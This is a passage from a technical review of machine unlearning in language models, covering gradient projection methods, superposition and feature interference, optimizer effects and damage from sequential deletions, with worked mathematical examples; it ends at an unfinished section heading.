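Across three projection methods and these three benchmarks, backGP reduced forgetting by 8.1 points on average and raised final accuracy by 5.9. It also made new tasks slightly harder to learn. With GPM, accuracy on a task just after training fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-100 and 4 on TinyImageNet. Peng and colleagues also protected the networks by freezing the biases, the normalisation parameters and one linear layer in each block. When those linear layers were not frozen, the ordinary projection methods did not prevent catastrophic forgetting.

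None of these experiments deleted knowledge, and the second projector could weaken deletion more than it weakens learning a new task. The change to the forgotten answer also passes through both projectors. If a hazardous question and a harmless one lead to the same words, their gradients at the layer's output may be similar, and protecting the harmless answer would then block much of the change to the hazardous one.

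Language models show some of the same concentration. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks at the strongest directions of the weight matrices, which take less computation to find than the Hessian. In the first attention layer of three models, it finds about 20% of the squared gradient in a block containing 5% of the entries. The paper penalises changes within such blocks during fine-tuning on mathematics. With the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on other benchmarks fell by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty made a difference of only 0.1 points.

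### Removing shared directions from a deletion

Two studies have tried a two-sided method on deletion. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) begin by comparing the updates that would delete different facts from a small Llama model. The update that deletes Paris as the capital of France had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the one that deletes Madrid as the capital of Spain, but only about 0.1 with those for more distant facts, such as one about the composition of salt. Much of the update therefore acts on what the two sentences about capitals have in common, such as the idea of a capital.

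They then tried to filter out the damage to the Spanish fact, using the capital of Italy as a guide to which weights were shared. When they blocked individual weights, the damage was still 33% as large as the useful forgetting. Blocking whole rows and columns lowered this to 5%. A weight gradient is a sum of products $\delta a^\top$, so a shared direction in $a$ or $\delta$ affects whole columns or rows, and a filter for single weights misses part of the effect.

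CIR removes shared directions before it forms these products:

1. Run the forget text through the model and collect each feed-forward layer's incoming activations and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the mean and the main directions of variation in each collection.
3. Remove the mean and the strongest directions (24 for activations and 36 for gradients) from every vector.
4. Multiply the remainders to form the weight update.

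This is algebraically the same two-sided projection as backGP, but the protected directions come from the forget text. Sondej and Yang assume that whatever many hazardous sentences share is not specific to any hazardous fact.

They used CIR to delete WMDP facts from Llama-3.1-8B, stopping when the loss on general Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They allowed the other methods a rise of 3%. They then fine-tuned each model on related hazardous facts to try to restore the deleted ones. After this attack, CIR had lowered accuracy on the biology questions 80 times as much as the best alternative, which means the alternative had lowered it by barely a percentage point. On the cybersecurity questions, CIR had lowered accuracy 30 times as much.

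A follow-up paper, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), supports the idea that the strongest directions are shared. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions of the activations on hazardous biology text accounted for 36.4% of the variance in activations on retained text. When projected onto the vocabulary, these directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and common words such as "the". The weaker directions responded to specific laboratory techniques.

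RepSelect shrinks the strong directions instead of removing them. The version that Sondej and colleagues now recommend divides each component of the update by the square of the retained gradient's singular value in that direction. This square approximates the variance on retained data. Suppose two directions weaken a hazardous answer equally, but retained activations vary 100 times as much along the first. An update of $(1,\,1)$ produces 2 units of forgetting and $100+1=101$ units of squared change on retained data. Dividing by the variances gives $(0.01,\,1)$. Multiplying this by ten gives $(0.1,\,10)$, which produces 10.1 units of forgetting for the same 101 units of squared change.

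Sondej and colleagues compared methods while allowing each the same amount of change on Wikipedia text. Shrinking both activations and gradients worked better than shrinking either alone, and without any shrinking the method couldn't delete the material within that limit. Across five datasets and three models, RepSelect lowered the probability of the deleted answers after a fine-tuning attack 4 to 40 times as much as the best alternative did. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1–2% of the original model's.

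These results show little damage to general abilities relative to the original model, but they don't show what happens to knowledge closely related to what was deleted. Moving the update out of common directions concentrates it in rare ones. Specialised but harmless virology may also depend on those rare directions, and general Wikipedia text and the MMLU average would reveal little of the loss.

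### Nearly orthogonal updates

A small error in the protected directions need not cause much damage. Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, gives a lower and an upper bound for fine-tuning that depend on this error. Let $S$ be the set of directions in which a method allows the weights to move, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of output gradients for a retained input $x$. Cosentino defines the worst first-order change per unit of movement as

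$$\varepsilon(S)=\max_{u\in S,\ \|u\|=1}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\|J(x)u\|^2}.$$

If $\varepsilon(S)$ is zero, no allowed update changes a retained output to first order. Otherwise, for small enough lengths $\rho$, the largest possible rise in retained loss satisfies

$$c\,\rho^2\varepsilon(S)^2+O(\rho^3)\ \le\ F_{\max}(S,\rho)\ \le\ \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\rho^2\varepsilon(S)^2+O(\rho^3).$$

Both bounds assume that the original model is well trained, so the retained loss has almost no slope. The lower bound also assumes that the loss has some minimum curvature along any direction that changes retained outputs. The upper bound also assumes that the loss has curvature of at most $\beta$ as a function of the outputs, and that all important curvature with respect to the weights comes from changes in the outputs.

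Since $\varepsilon(S)$ is squared, a tenfold smaller error cuts the worst damage to a hundredth. But the length of the update is also squared, and a projected deletion needs a longer update when the forget set is close to the retained knowledge. In a linear model that fits $x_q$ exactly, with half the squared error as its loss, the worst damage is exactly $\frac12\rho^2\varepsilon^2$. An error of 0.1 then allows damage of at most 0.005 for an update of length 1. But if only a tenth of $x_f$ lies outside the protected directions, the update needs a length of 10 and the damage can reach 0.5. An unprojected update would do about as much damage to such a close neighbour. Projection doesn't help here because the error in the protected direction is as large as the part of $x_f$ that the deletion can use.

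The lower bound shows only that some allowed update does this much harm, and the update used for deletion may be a different one. But Peng and colleagues' measurements make it risky to assume that a real update will behave like an average one.

### How far the weights move

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, found that a local approximation can be very accurate and still fail to predict a whole run. They used LoRA to fine-tune language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, teaching them invented facts in some runs and replacing true facts with false ones in others. In each run, they tracked 64 other facts that the model should have kept. They counted a fact as forgotten once its margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely of three alternatives, fell below zero.

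They did one reference run, then repeated it with small nudges to the weights along eight directions and recorded how the margins changed. A linear model based on these measurements predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but all five forecasts they built on it failed. One forecast was that rotating artificial noise added to the training would change the rate of forgetting by 14.5 percentage points, but the rate changed by only 3.2. In another, a statistic that had ranked facts by prediction error with a correlation of 0.64 had a correlation of only 0.08 on new facts.

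The nudges were too small to show what would happen over a full run. In the smallest model, Su and Zhang checked the approximation up to a weight change of 0.08, but forgetting a fact requires a change of about 1.4, roughly 18 times as large. Random differences between training batches alone moved the weights by about 0.77 in 40 steps. Su and Zhang also prove that two training processes can behave identically throughout the tested region and differently outside it, so more precise local measurements wouldn't solve the problem.

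They therefore turned to a more modest question, which was how likely a fact's margin is to reach a boundary just above zero during the run. Their bound uses four quantities:

- $a$ is the smallest distance between the margin and the boundary in the reference run.
- $V$ is an estimate of how much the margin varies between runs.
- $c$ limits how far one training step can move the margin.
- $R$ limits the error that arises because the margin's sensitivity to the weights changes during training.

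If $R$ is smaller than $a$, the probability of reaching the boundary in the linear model is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\left(V+c\,(a-R)/3\right)}\right).$$

For example, with $a=1$, $V=0.1$ and $c=0.05$, the bound is about 1% if $R$ is zero and about 20% if $R$ is 0.4. Once $R\ge a$, the change in sensitivity could use up the whole safety margin, so the formula gives no guarantee.

Su and Zhang tested the full bound and a simpler version that sets $R$ to zero. They used 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed, usually with 32 test runs per condition. Of the facts that the model hadn't already forgotten in the reference run, the simpler version classified 81% as safe, meaning less than a 5% chance of being forgotten, and the full bound classified only 24% as safe. The simpler version failed on 34 facts, across 14 conditions. All 34 had $R\ge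 a$, and their margins varied about 15 times as much as the linear model predicted. In 34,256 tests, each of one fact in one run, the models didn't forget any of the facts that the full bound classified as safe.

The condition $R\ge a$ identifies facts for which the approximation may fail, but most of those facts survived every run. Su and Zhang noticed the pattern only after seeing some of the results. They then planned two confirmatory studies with 43 conditions in total. The full bound held in all 43, and the simpler bound failed on only three facts, each with $R\ge a$. The second study produced only one of those failures, too few for the planned test, so the evidence for where failures occur still comes mainly from the earlier data.

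These tests covered fine-tuning and replacing facts, but not deleting facts without a replacement. A developer could make similar measurements before a deletion, but would need a reference run of that deletion. Measurements from the start of a run would not be enough.

### Why gradient ascent keeps going

Gradient ascent makes the distance problem worse because it has no natural stopping point. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) analysed this for the usual language-model loss. If $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere, the gradient with respect to the scores is $p-e_y$. This gradient grows as ascent makes the correct answer less likely. With two possible answers, its length is 0.01 when the correct answer has a probability of 99%, 0.71 at 50% and 1.40 at 1%.

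They prove that if ascent drives the loss to infinity, the scores must also grow without limit. If the activations entering the last layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must grow without limit too. Otherwise, the gradients can become arbitrarily large. In practice, training stops long before the loss becomes infinite, but Garg and colleagues found excessive growth in the weights even when they combined ascent with training on retained data.

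Projection restricts the direction of this growth but not its length. In the linear example, an error of 0.01 in the protected directions causes damage of at most 0.00005 after the weights move by 1, but up to 0.5 after they move by 100. Negative preference optimization reduces this risk because its updates shrink as the answer becomes unlikely.

To solve this problem, Garg and colleagues apply a bounded function, such as $\tanh$ or sine, to every entry of the weight change that LoRA produces. On three unlearning benchmarks, with models of up to 8 billion weights, they report much better forgetting than with earlier LoRA methods, with no loss of performance on what the model should keep. But the overall change can still be large, because a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and entries between −1 and 1 can have a length of 4,096.

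The bounded function could also undo a projection. The row $(3,\,-4)$ has no effect on $x_q$, but applying $\tanh$ to each entry gives about $(0.995,\,-0.999)$, which changes the output on $x_q$ by 0.2. A developer who wants both protections would have to bound the matrix first and then project it.

### Knowledge missing from the retain set

A more accurate projection doesn't protect knowledge that the retain set doesn't represent. Cosentino points out that the original training data are unavailable for most pretrained models. PLATE therefore uses the weights to estimate which directions to protect. It looks for groups of neurons with nearly parallel weight vectors and treats their shared directions as important to the original data. It then adds an update, $BAQ^\top$, to each chosen layer. $Q$ keeps the update away from the estimated input directions, $B$ limits it to neurons that seem redundant,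 and only $A$ is trained.

In Cosentino's fine-tuning experiments, PLATE preserved old abilities better than ordinary LoRA with a similar number of trainable weights. But the theoretical link between repeated neurons and training data comes from a simplified linear network. Directions that many neurons share are also more likely to represent common knowledge than a specialised topic such as introductory virology.

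Another approach is to have the model generate the missing examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, do this as follows:

1. Place a short sequence of trainable vectors before the original model's input, so that the model generates artificial text.
2. Take a trial training step on the new task and adjust the vectors to find text on which this step changes the model most.
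3. Compute the gradient of the difference between the original and current models on that text.
4. Keep the new task's update from conflicting with this gradient, and steer later artificial text towards gradients that differ from earlier ones.

They fine-tuned six language models on 15 tasks in sequence and used MMLU to measure general knowledge. Average accuracy was 3.5% higher and forgetting 3.7% lower than with the best earlier methods. As with GU, the protected gradient is zero at the first step.

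To use this method for deletion, a developer would need a way to exclude hazardous material from the text it protects. Step 2 searches for the text that the update damages most, which in a deletion should be the forget set itself. Without that exclusion, the method could protect the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. But excluding everything similar to the hazardous material would also leave the most closely related harmless text unprotected.

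### What Adam does to a projected step

Even a perfect projector fails if Adam rescales the update afterwards, for example by turning $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ into $(1,\,-1)$. Adam divides the running average of each gradient entry by the square root of the running average of that entry's square, so the gradient's overall size largely cancels out.

A smaller projected gradient doesn't make the error smaller, because Adam also turns $(0.006,\,-0.008)$ into roughly $(1,\,-1)$. Even if projection removes nearly all of a gradient, Adam can scale the remainder back up to a full-sized step. With a step size of 0.001, each step changes the output on $x_q$ by 0.0002, and a thousand steps change it by 0.2.

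Projecting Adam's final step restores the orthogonality, but the network may still respond less predictably than under plain gradient descent. When Su and Zhang doubled a small change to the weights under gradient descent, its effect on the margins roughly doubled throughout the run. Under Adam, this stopped holding after about ten steps, so their bounds cover only gradient descent.

Some deletion methods avoid rescaling each entry of the update separately. Sondej and Yang multiply the whole update by a single number, which fixes its length without changing its direction. RepSelect goes through the forget set once, adds up the gradients and changes the weights in a single step. It performed about as well as versions that made several passes.

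## What changes when features share directions?

Projection works only if some direction affects the deleted knowledge and nothing that the network should keep, and large networks may have no such direction. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is about viruses", that a network represents as a direction in activation space. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other. In this arrangement, called superposition, a change aimed at one feature can affect others on unrelated subjects.

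### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, the network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

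Elhage and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. For a network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\ne j} I_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum rewards the network for storing a feature at all, and the second penalises overlap with the others. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never pays. With it, the network can discard some of the interference, because a feature that is absent but gets pushed below zero still comes out as zero. Opposite features do cancel when both are present, but if each is present 10% of the time, independently of the other, this happens in only 1% of inputs.

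*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that frequent or important features tend to get directions that overlap less with others, while rare ones can be packed together with less harm to performance. Expert virology and the harmless specialist knowledge related to it are both rare in ordinary text, so the model may store both in directions shared with many other features.

In the pentagon, no update can delete one feature without affecting another. Suppose a change to the next layer's weights lowers that layer's output by $v\cdot w_i$ for an input that contains only feature $i$. Deleting feature 1 requires $v\cdot w_1=1$, and protecting the rest requires $v$ to be orthogonal to the other four directions. Those four span the plane, so only $v=0$ is orthogonal to them all, and it doesn't delete feature 1. The table shows what happens if the developer uses $v=w_1$ or chooses $v$ to protect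 feature 2.

| Feature | Change in output with $v=w_1$ | With feature 2 protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (deleted) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.81 | +1 |
| 4 | +0.81 | +0.62 |
| 5 | −0.31 | −0.62 |
| Sum of squared changes on features 2–5 | 1.5 | 1.76 |

### A hundred thousand features in a thousand dimensions

The same calculation works for any number of features. Suppose $N$ features of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, in the sense that the squared overlaps of any vector $v$ with all of them add up to $\frac{N}{m}\|v\|^2$. An update that deletes feature $f$ needs $v\cdot w_f=1$, so $v$ has a length of at least 1. The squared changes on all the other features then add up to at least

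$$\frac{N}{m}-1,$$

and the plain choice $v=w_f$ achieves this minimum. In such a layer, projection can only move the damage around or add to it.

With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, which is an angle of 88 degrees. This looks harmless, but there are 99,999 other features, and the squared overlaps with all of them add up to 99. Protecting a random selection of features makes the total worse, because the update has to get longer to delete $f$ with what is left of its direction:

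| Features protected | Share of all features | Length of update | Sum of squared changes on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 99 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 1.4 | 199 |
| 900 | 0.9% | 3.2 | 999 |
| 990 | 0.99% | 10 | 9,999 |

With 1,000 independent features protected, 1% of the total, the deletion becomes impossible. This is why practical methods settle for approximate null spaces.

A total of 99 would be ruinous if every feature were active at once. With random signs, the disturbance on such an input would be about $\sqrt{99}\approx 10$, ten times the size of the intended change. But if only 50 of the other features are active, each at strength 1, most of the overlaps don't come into play, and the ones that do partly cancel. The typical disturbance is then

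$$\sqrt{50/1000}\approx 0.22.$$

The worst case is still much worse than this. If the directions are random and an input contains the 50 features that overlap most with $f$, and their effects all add up, the disturbance is about 6. A guarantee for every possible input has to allow for this one, however unlikely.

Whether projection is worthwhile also depends on how often features are active. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that expected interference depends on the other features' frequency as well as their overlaps. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 features are common, each active in half of all inputs, and the rest are each active in one input in 4,000. An average input then contains 250 common features and about 25 rare ones, and deletion without projection disturbs it by about 0.52. Using projection to protect the 500 common features lowers this to 0.22, although it doubles the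 squared change on each rare feature.

The average improves because most active features are common. But protecting common features increases the disturbance for inputs with more rare features than common ones, which might include a specialist text on harmless virology. A retain set may not reveal this, because a feature active in one input in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000.

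### Editing one fact and changing another

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of overlap in real language models to find out why a model breaks down after dozens or hundreds of edits to individual facts. Two common editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat the second weight matrix of a feed-forward block as a store of facts, where the matrix's input activation is the key to a fact and its output is the value.

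To change the value for key $k_e$ by $\delta$, these methods use a formula that also changes the response to any other key $k_j$ by $p(k_e,k_j)\,\delta$, where

$$p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e}$$

and $C=KK^\top$ is built from a matrix $K$ of existing keys. Apart from $C^{-1}$, this is the ratio of damage to forgetting from the inner-product rule. Dividing by $C$ steers the edit away from directions in which the keys vary a lot, much as RepSelect does. It gives the smallest total squared change over the keys in $K$, but this total is zero only if the edited key is orthogonal to all the others after the same rescaling. That can't be true of every key once there are more keys than dimensions.

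Hu and colleagues computed $p$ for every pair among 128 subjects, in 11 models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. They found nonzero overlaps in every layer of every model, most of them close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped heavily. In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a $p$ above 0.95. In GPT-J it was 1.00, so editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's.

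The value was also 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues find this surprising for products of different companies, but both names end in ".1", and the two Vladimirs' surnames end in the same letters. A first layer has processed little beyond the words themselves, so these overlaps may come from spelling. The pairs would then be similar in form, like the questions in Chang and Lee's experiment, and their overlap wouldn't show that the model had run out of room for separate facts.

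The overlap matrices looked cleaner in larger models, which suggests less interference. Hu and colleagues also support this with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. It generally rose with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. But kurtosis measures how concentrated the overlap is in a few pairs, not how much overlap there is, since doubling every overlap would leave it unchanged. High kurtosis would mean that deleting a fact leaves most others nearly safe but puts a few at serious risk.

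The formula applies directly to deletions that use an editing method to replace a fact with a refusal. But it describes only one layer's response, and a small change there may not affect the answer after later layers process it. Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason that repeated editing fails. Their measurements show that keys overlap, but don't distinguish overlap caused by a lack of space in the model from overlap caused by similar inputs.

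### Which features get lost

Overlap makes interference possible, but the training decides which features change. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as something that happens to a feature's vector $\phi_i$. It can rotate towards other features, or it can shrink, which they call fading. Either can reduce the feature's allocated capacity,

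$$C_i=\frac{\|\phi_i\|^4}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}.$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if it has a dimension to itself, 0.4 if it is one of the features in the pentagon, and 0.01 if it is one of the 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. A feature can keep its capacity but change direction while later layers still read the old one, which Masip and colleagues call readout misalignment.

Realigning the readout can recover a feature that a deletion has misaligned, but later layers can't restore lost capacity. If a deletion only misaligns the features behind introductory virology, brief training on that subject might bring it back. An attacker could restore the hazardous knowledge in the same way if its features were also only misaligned.

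Masip and colleagues then analyse a simple model whose output is $w^\top\Phi f(x)$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are the feature vectors, $f(x)$ says how active each feature is, and $w$ reads out the answer. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, a training step changes its vector by

$$\Delta\phi=-\eta\,(w^\top\phi-y)\,w,$$

where $y$ is the new target. A feature that is inactive in the new task doesn't move at all, so the best case is two tasks with no features in common. Weight decay can spoil even this, because it shrinks unused features. The worst case is a shared feature that now has to support the opposite answer. If the output is 1, a new target of 1 leaves the vector alone, a target of 0 moves it by $\eta$ times $w$, and a target of −1 moves it twice as far.

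Deletion can come close to the worst case, because a feature such as "virus" may have to support both a refusal and a proper answer. Having many readouts makes this worse, because in a layer of $m$ dimensions with $p$ readout vectors, a feature can go unread by all of them only in the remaining $m-p$ dimensions. A language model has a readout vector for every word in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands, so there may be no such dimensions left. Masip and colleagues also found that depth made forgetting worse in their toy model.

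Heavily overlapping features are not always the ones that disappear. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, generated artificial data from known features, so that they could follow each one while a network learned several tasks in sequence. They recorded two quantities throughout training:

- **Strength** is the length of the vector that the network produces for an input containing only that feature.
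- **Overlap** is the sum of squared projections of all the other features onto its direction.

They then fitted an equation that uses a feature's current strength, its overlap and the time since it first appeared to predict how fast its strength changes. The largest losses occurred in weak features with high overlap. Strong features held up well despite high overlap, and among them more overlap sometimes went with slightly better retention. Features were also more fragile soon after the network first learned them.

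One plausible reason is that the same disturbance affects a weak feature more. A change of 0.22 is 22% of a feature with strength 1 but 73% of one with strength 0.3. If this carries over to deletion, a half-learned feature could be damaged much more than a well-learned one that overlaps equally with the deleted feature.

There are two reasons for caution. Wasilewski and colleagues kept retraining the network on stored examples of old tasks, whereas a developer deleting knowledge can't retrain the model on everything it knows. Also, a shorter feature vector doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

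### When overlap follows meaning

The estimate of 0.22 assumes that features are spread evenly and that their overlaps have random signs. Real features are often correlated, and a network can use those correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained an autoencoder like Elhage and colleagues' toy model on real text from Wikipedia articles. Its features were the 10,000 most frequent words in those articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and the network had to record which of them appeared in each passage.

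With few dimensions or with weight decay, the network gave related words similar directions. The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay close to "December". When both words appear in a passage, the overlap between their directions helps the network recover both, so Prieto and colleagues call the interference constructive. In the ideal case, where the data fit into the available dimensions, the other features supply a share $1-\|w_i\|^2$ of the signal for feature $i$, which is 40% if $\|w_i\|^2$ is 0.6.

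Constructive interference helps the original model but makes deletion riskier. A neighbour that gets 40% of its signal from related features could lose much of it when a developer deletes them. The errors are also less likely to cancel. If ten related features are active together and each overlaps with the deleted one by 0.2, the disturbance is about 0.6 when the signs are random but 2 when they agree. Unrelated features would be safer. This pattern fits the experiments on language models better than an even spread would, because the damage there is usually worst for close neighbours.

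Even when there are more features than dimensions, some groups of features can avoid interfering with each other at all. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane, so the two groups don't interfere.

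Deleting "rock" with $v=w_{\text{rock}}$ lowers the output for "rock" by 1, raises it by 0.5 for both "paper" and "scissors", and leaves "heads" and "tails" unchanged. Projection can therefore protect the coin toss exactly, but it can't protect both "paper" and "scissors" while still deleting "rock", because those two directions span the plane that contains "rock". In a model organised like this, a developer could remove all of virology without affecting history but might be unable to remove hazardous virology without affecting introductory virology.

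Ivanov and colleagues distinguish this structural interference from incidental interference, where a model stores two unrelated subjects in the same directions because they almost never appear together. Damage from incidental overlap would be more surprising, since nobody choosing a retain set would think to include the other subject. They prove that features separate into different subspaces when the toy model uses all of its capacity. Their tools apply to any weight matrix, but the proof doesn't extend to large language models.

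### Are neurons already clean?

Several studies from late 2026 cast doubt on how much networks mix unrelated concepts. They concern neurons, the hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward blocks. Researchers had long found neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main examples. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

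Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. The claim most relevant to deletion is that a small image network used one neuron for a broad category, such as many kinds of car, rather than for unrelated things, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave the same way, a shortage of neurons would put related knowledge at much greater risk from deletion than unrelated knowledge, and a larger model might have separate neurons for subjects that share one in a smaller model.

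A neuron with one clear function can still contribute to many facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once about 1% of the time or less. They also describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

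By Shone and Dunlap's standard this neuron is easy to interpret, because it adds the same name both times. But a developer who switched it off to remove knowledge of the hacking tool would also weaken an answer about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. Facts that share some of these neurons aren't orthogonal, even if each neuron is easy to interpret. For example, if two facts each activate ten neurons equally and share three of them, the cosine similarity of their activations is 0.3. Shared neurons can also explain why Hu and colleagues found overlapping facts in the activations that enter a feed-forward block's second matrix, even if most neurons there are easy to interpret.

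Neuron activity is sparse, which should keep average interference low. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word through only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts used for each word raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to extract such features.

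*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each word fell with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. By analogy with the earlier estimate, the typical disturbance depends on the number of active features divided by the number of dimensions, so the falling share is encouraging despite the rising number.

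*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition, for instance when the features are orthogonal but don't line up with individual neurons. Even if each neuron responds to only one concept, features could still share directions in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 dimensions, while each feed-forward block has 14,336 neurons.

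Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs it more and partly because compression everywhere would cause too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the narrow residual stream. Features that never occur together could then still have strong connections, which would be useless or harmful.

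If this picture is right, the damage from a deletion depends partly on which weights it changes. A feed-forward block's first matrix takes the residual stream as input, and its second matrix takes the neuron activations. A projected change to the second matrix would have more dimensions available, and perhaps directions shared by fewer features. This is an inference from the geometry, and none of these studies compared deletions in the two matrices.

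### The missing measurement

This account also assumes that features are directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other vectors each steered towards a task of their own, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Exact protection of activations doesn't need the assumption, because a layer that receives and returns the same numbers as before the deletion behaves the same way whatever they represent. Approximate protection is less secure, because a leftover disturbance of 0.22 might have no effect, or it might change an answer in a way that its size and direction don't predict.

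Nobody seems to have measured how much the features behind hazardous knowledge overlap with those behind related harmless knowledge. The main difficulty is that an exact measurement requires knowing a model's true features, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that researchers know these in toy models but not in real ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes estimating the amount of superposition with sparse autoencoders, but an error in the extracted features would carry over to the estimate. Wybitul and colleagues' separation experiment comes closest to measuring the overlap, but it compared activations for whole subjects rather than individual features.

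An experimenter could start with the residual stream and the neurons of one model. Before the deletion, they would estimate how much the relevant features overlap in each, how strong the features are and how often they are active. Afterwards, they would check whether these estimates predict the damage to individual facts better than the inner product of output gradients does. If they don't, superposition may explain why damage happens without helping anyone predict it.

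The deletion method would also need to be chosen carefully, because one that only blocks access to a fact could leave every shared direction intact. Low damage from such a method wouldn't show that removing the fact is harmless. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined published models that had supposedly unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

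## Does damage accumulate over repeated deletions?

Deletion requests usually arrive over months or years, as people ask for their data to be removed and publishers object to different books. If a developer applies each deletion to the model left by the previous one, the requests form a sequence of tasks, as in continual learning. A new deletion can then damage retained knowledge and weaken earlier deletions.

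Suppose a linear model outputs 1 for both $x_f=(1,\,0)$ and $x_q=(0.8,\,0.6)$. Deleting $x_f$ by changing the weights by $(-1,\,0)$ lowers its output to 0 and also lowers the output on $x_q$ to 0.2. If the next request is to delete $x_q$, lowering its output by 1 takes it to −0.8 and takes the output on $x_f$ from 0 to −0.8, although a step one-fifth as long would have brought the output on $x_q$ to 0.

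If $x_q$ is a retained example, the next request can instead undo most of the deletion of $x_f$. Training on $x_q$ during that request raises its output from 0.2 back to 1, which also raises the output on $x_f$ by 0.64, even though the model isn't trained on $x_f$ again.

Deleted knowledge can return during later deletions in both language models and image generators. In *Forgetting-MarI*, a 2025 paper on removing only the information that a forget set adds, gradient ascent with a KL penalty tended to bring back what earlier deletions had removed over a sequence of three deletions. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) studies deleted images that reappear during later deletions. *ICCU* (2026) adds the requirement that the final model shouldn't depend on the order of the deletion requests.

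### When each deletion costs more than the last

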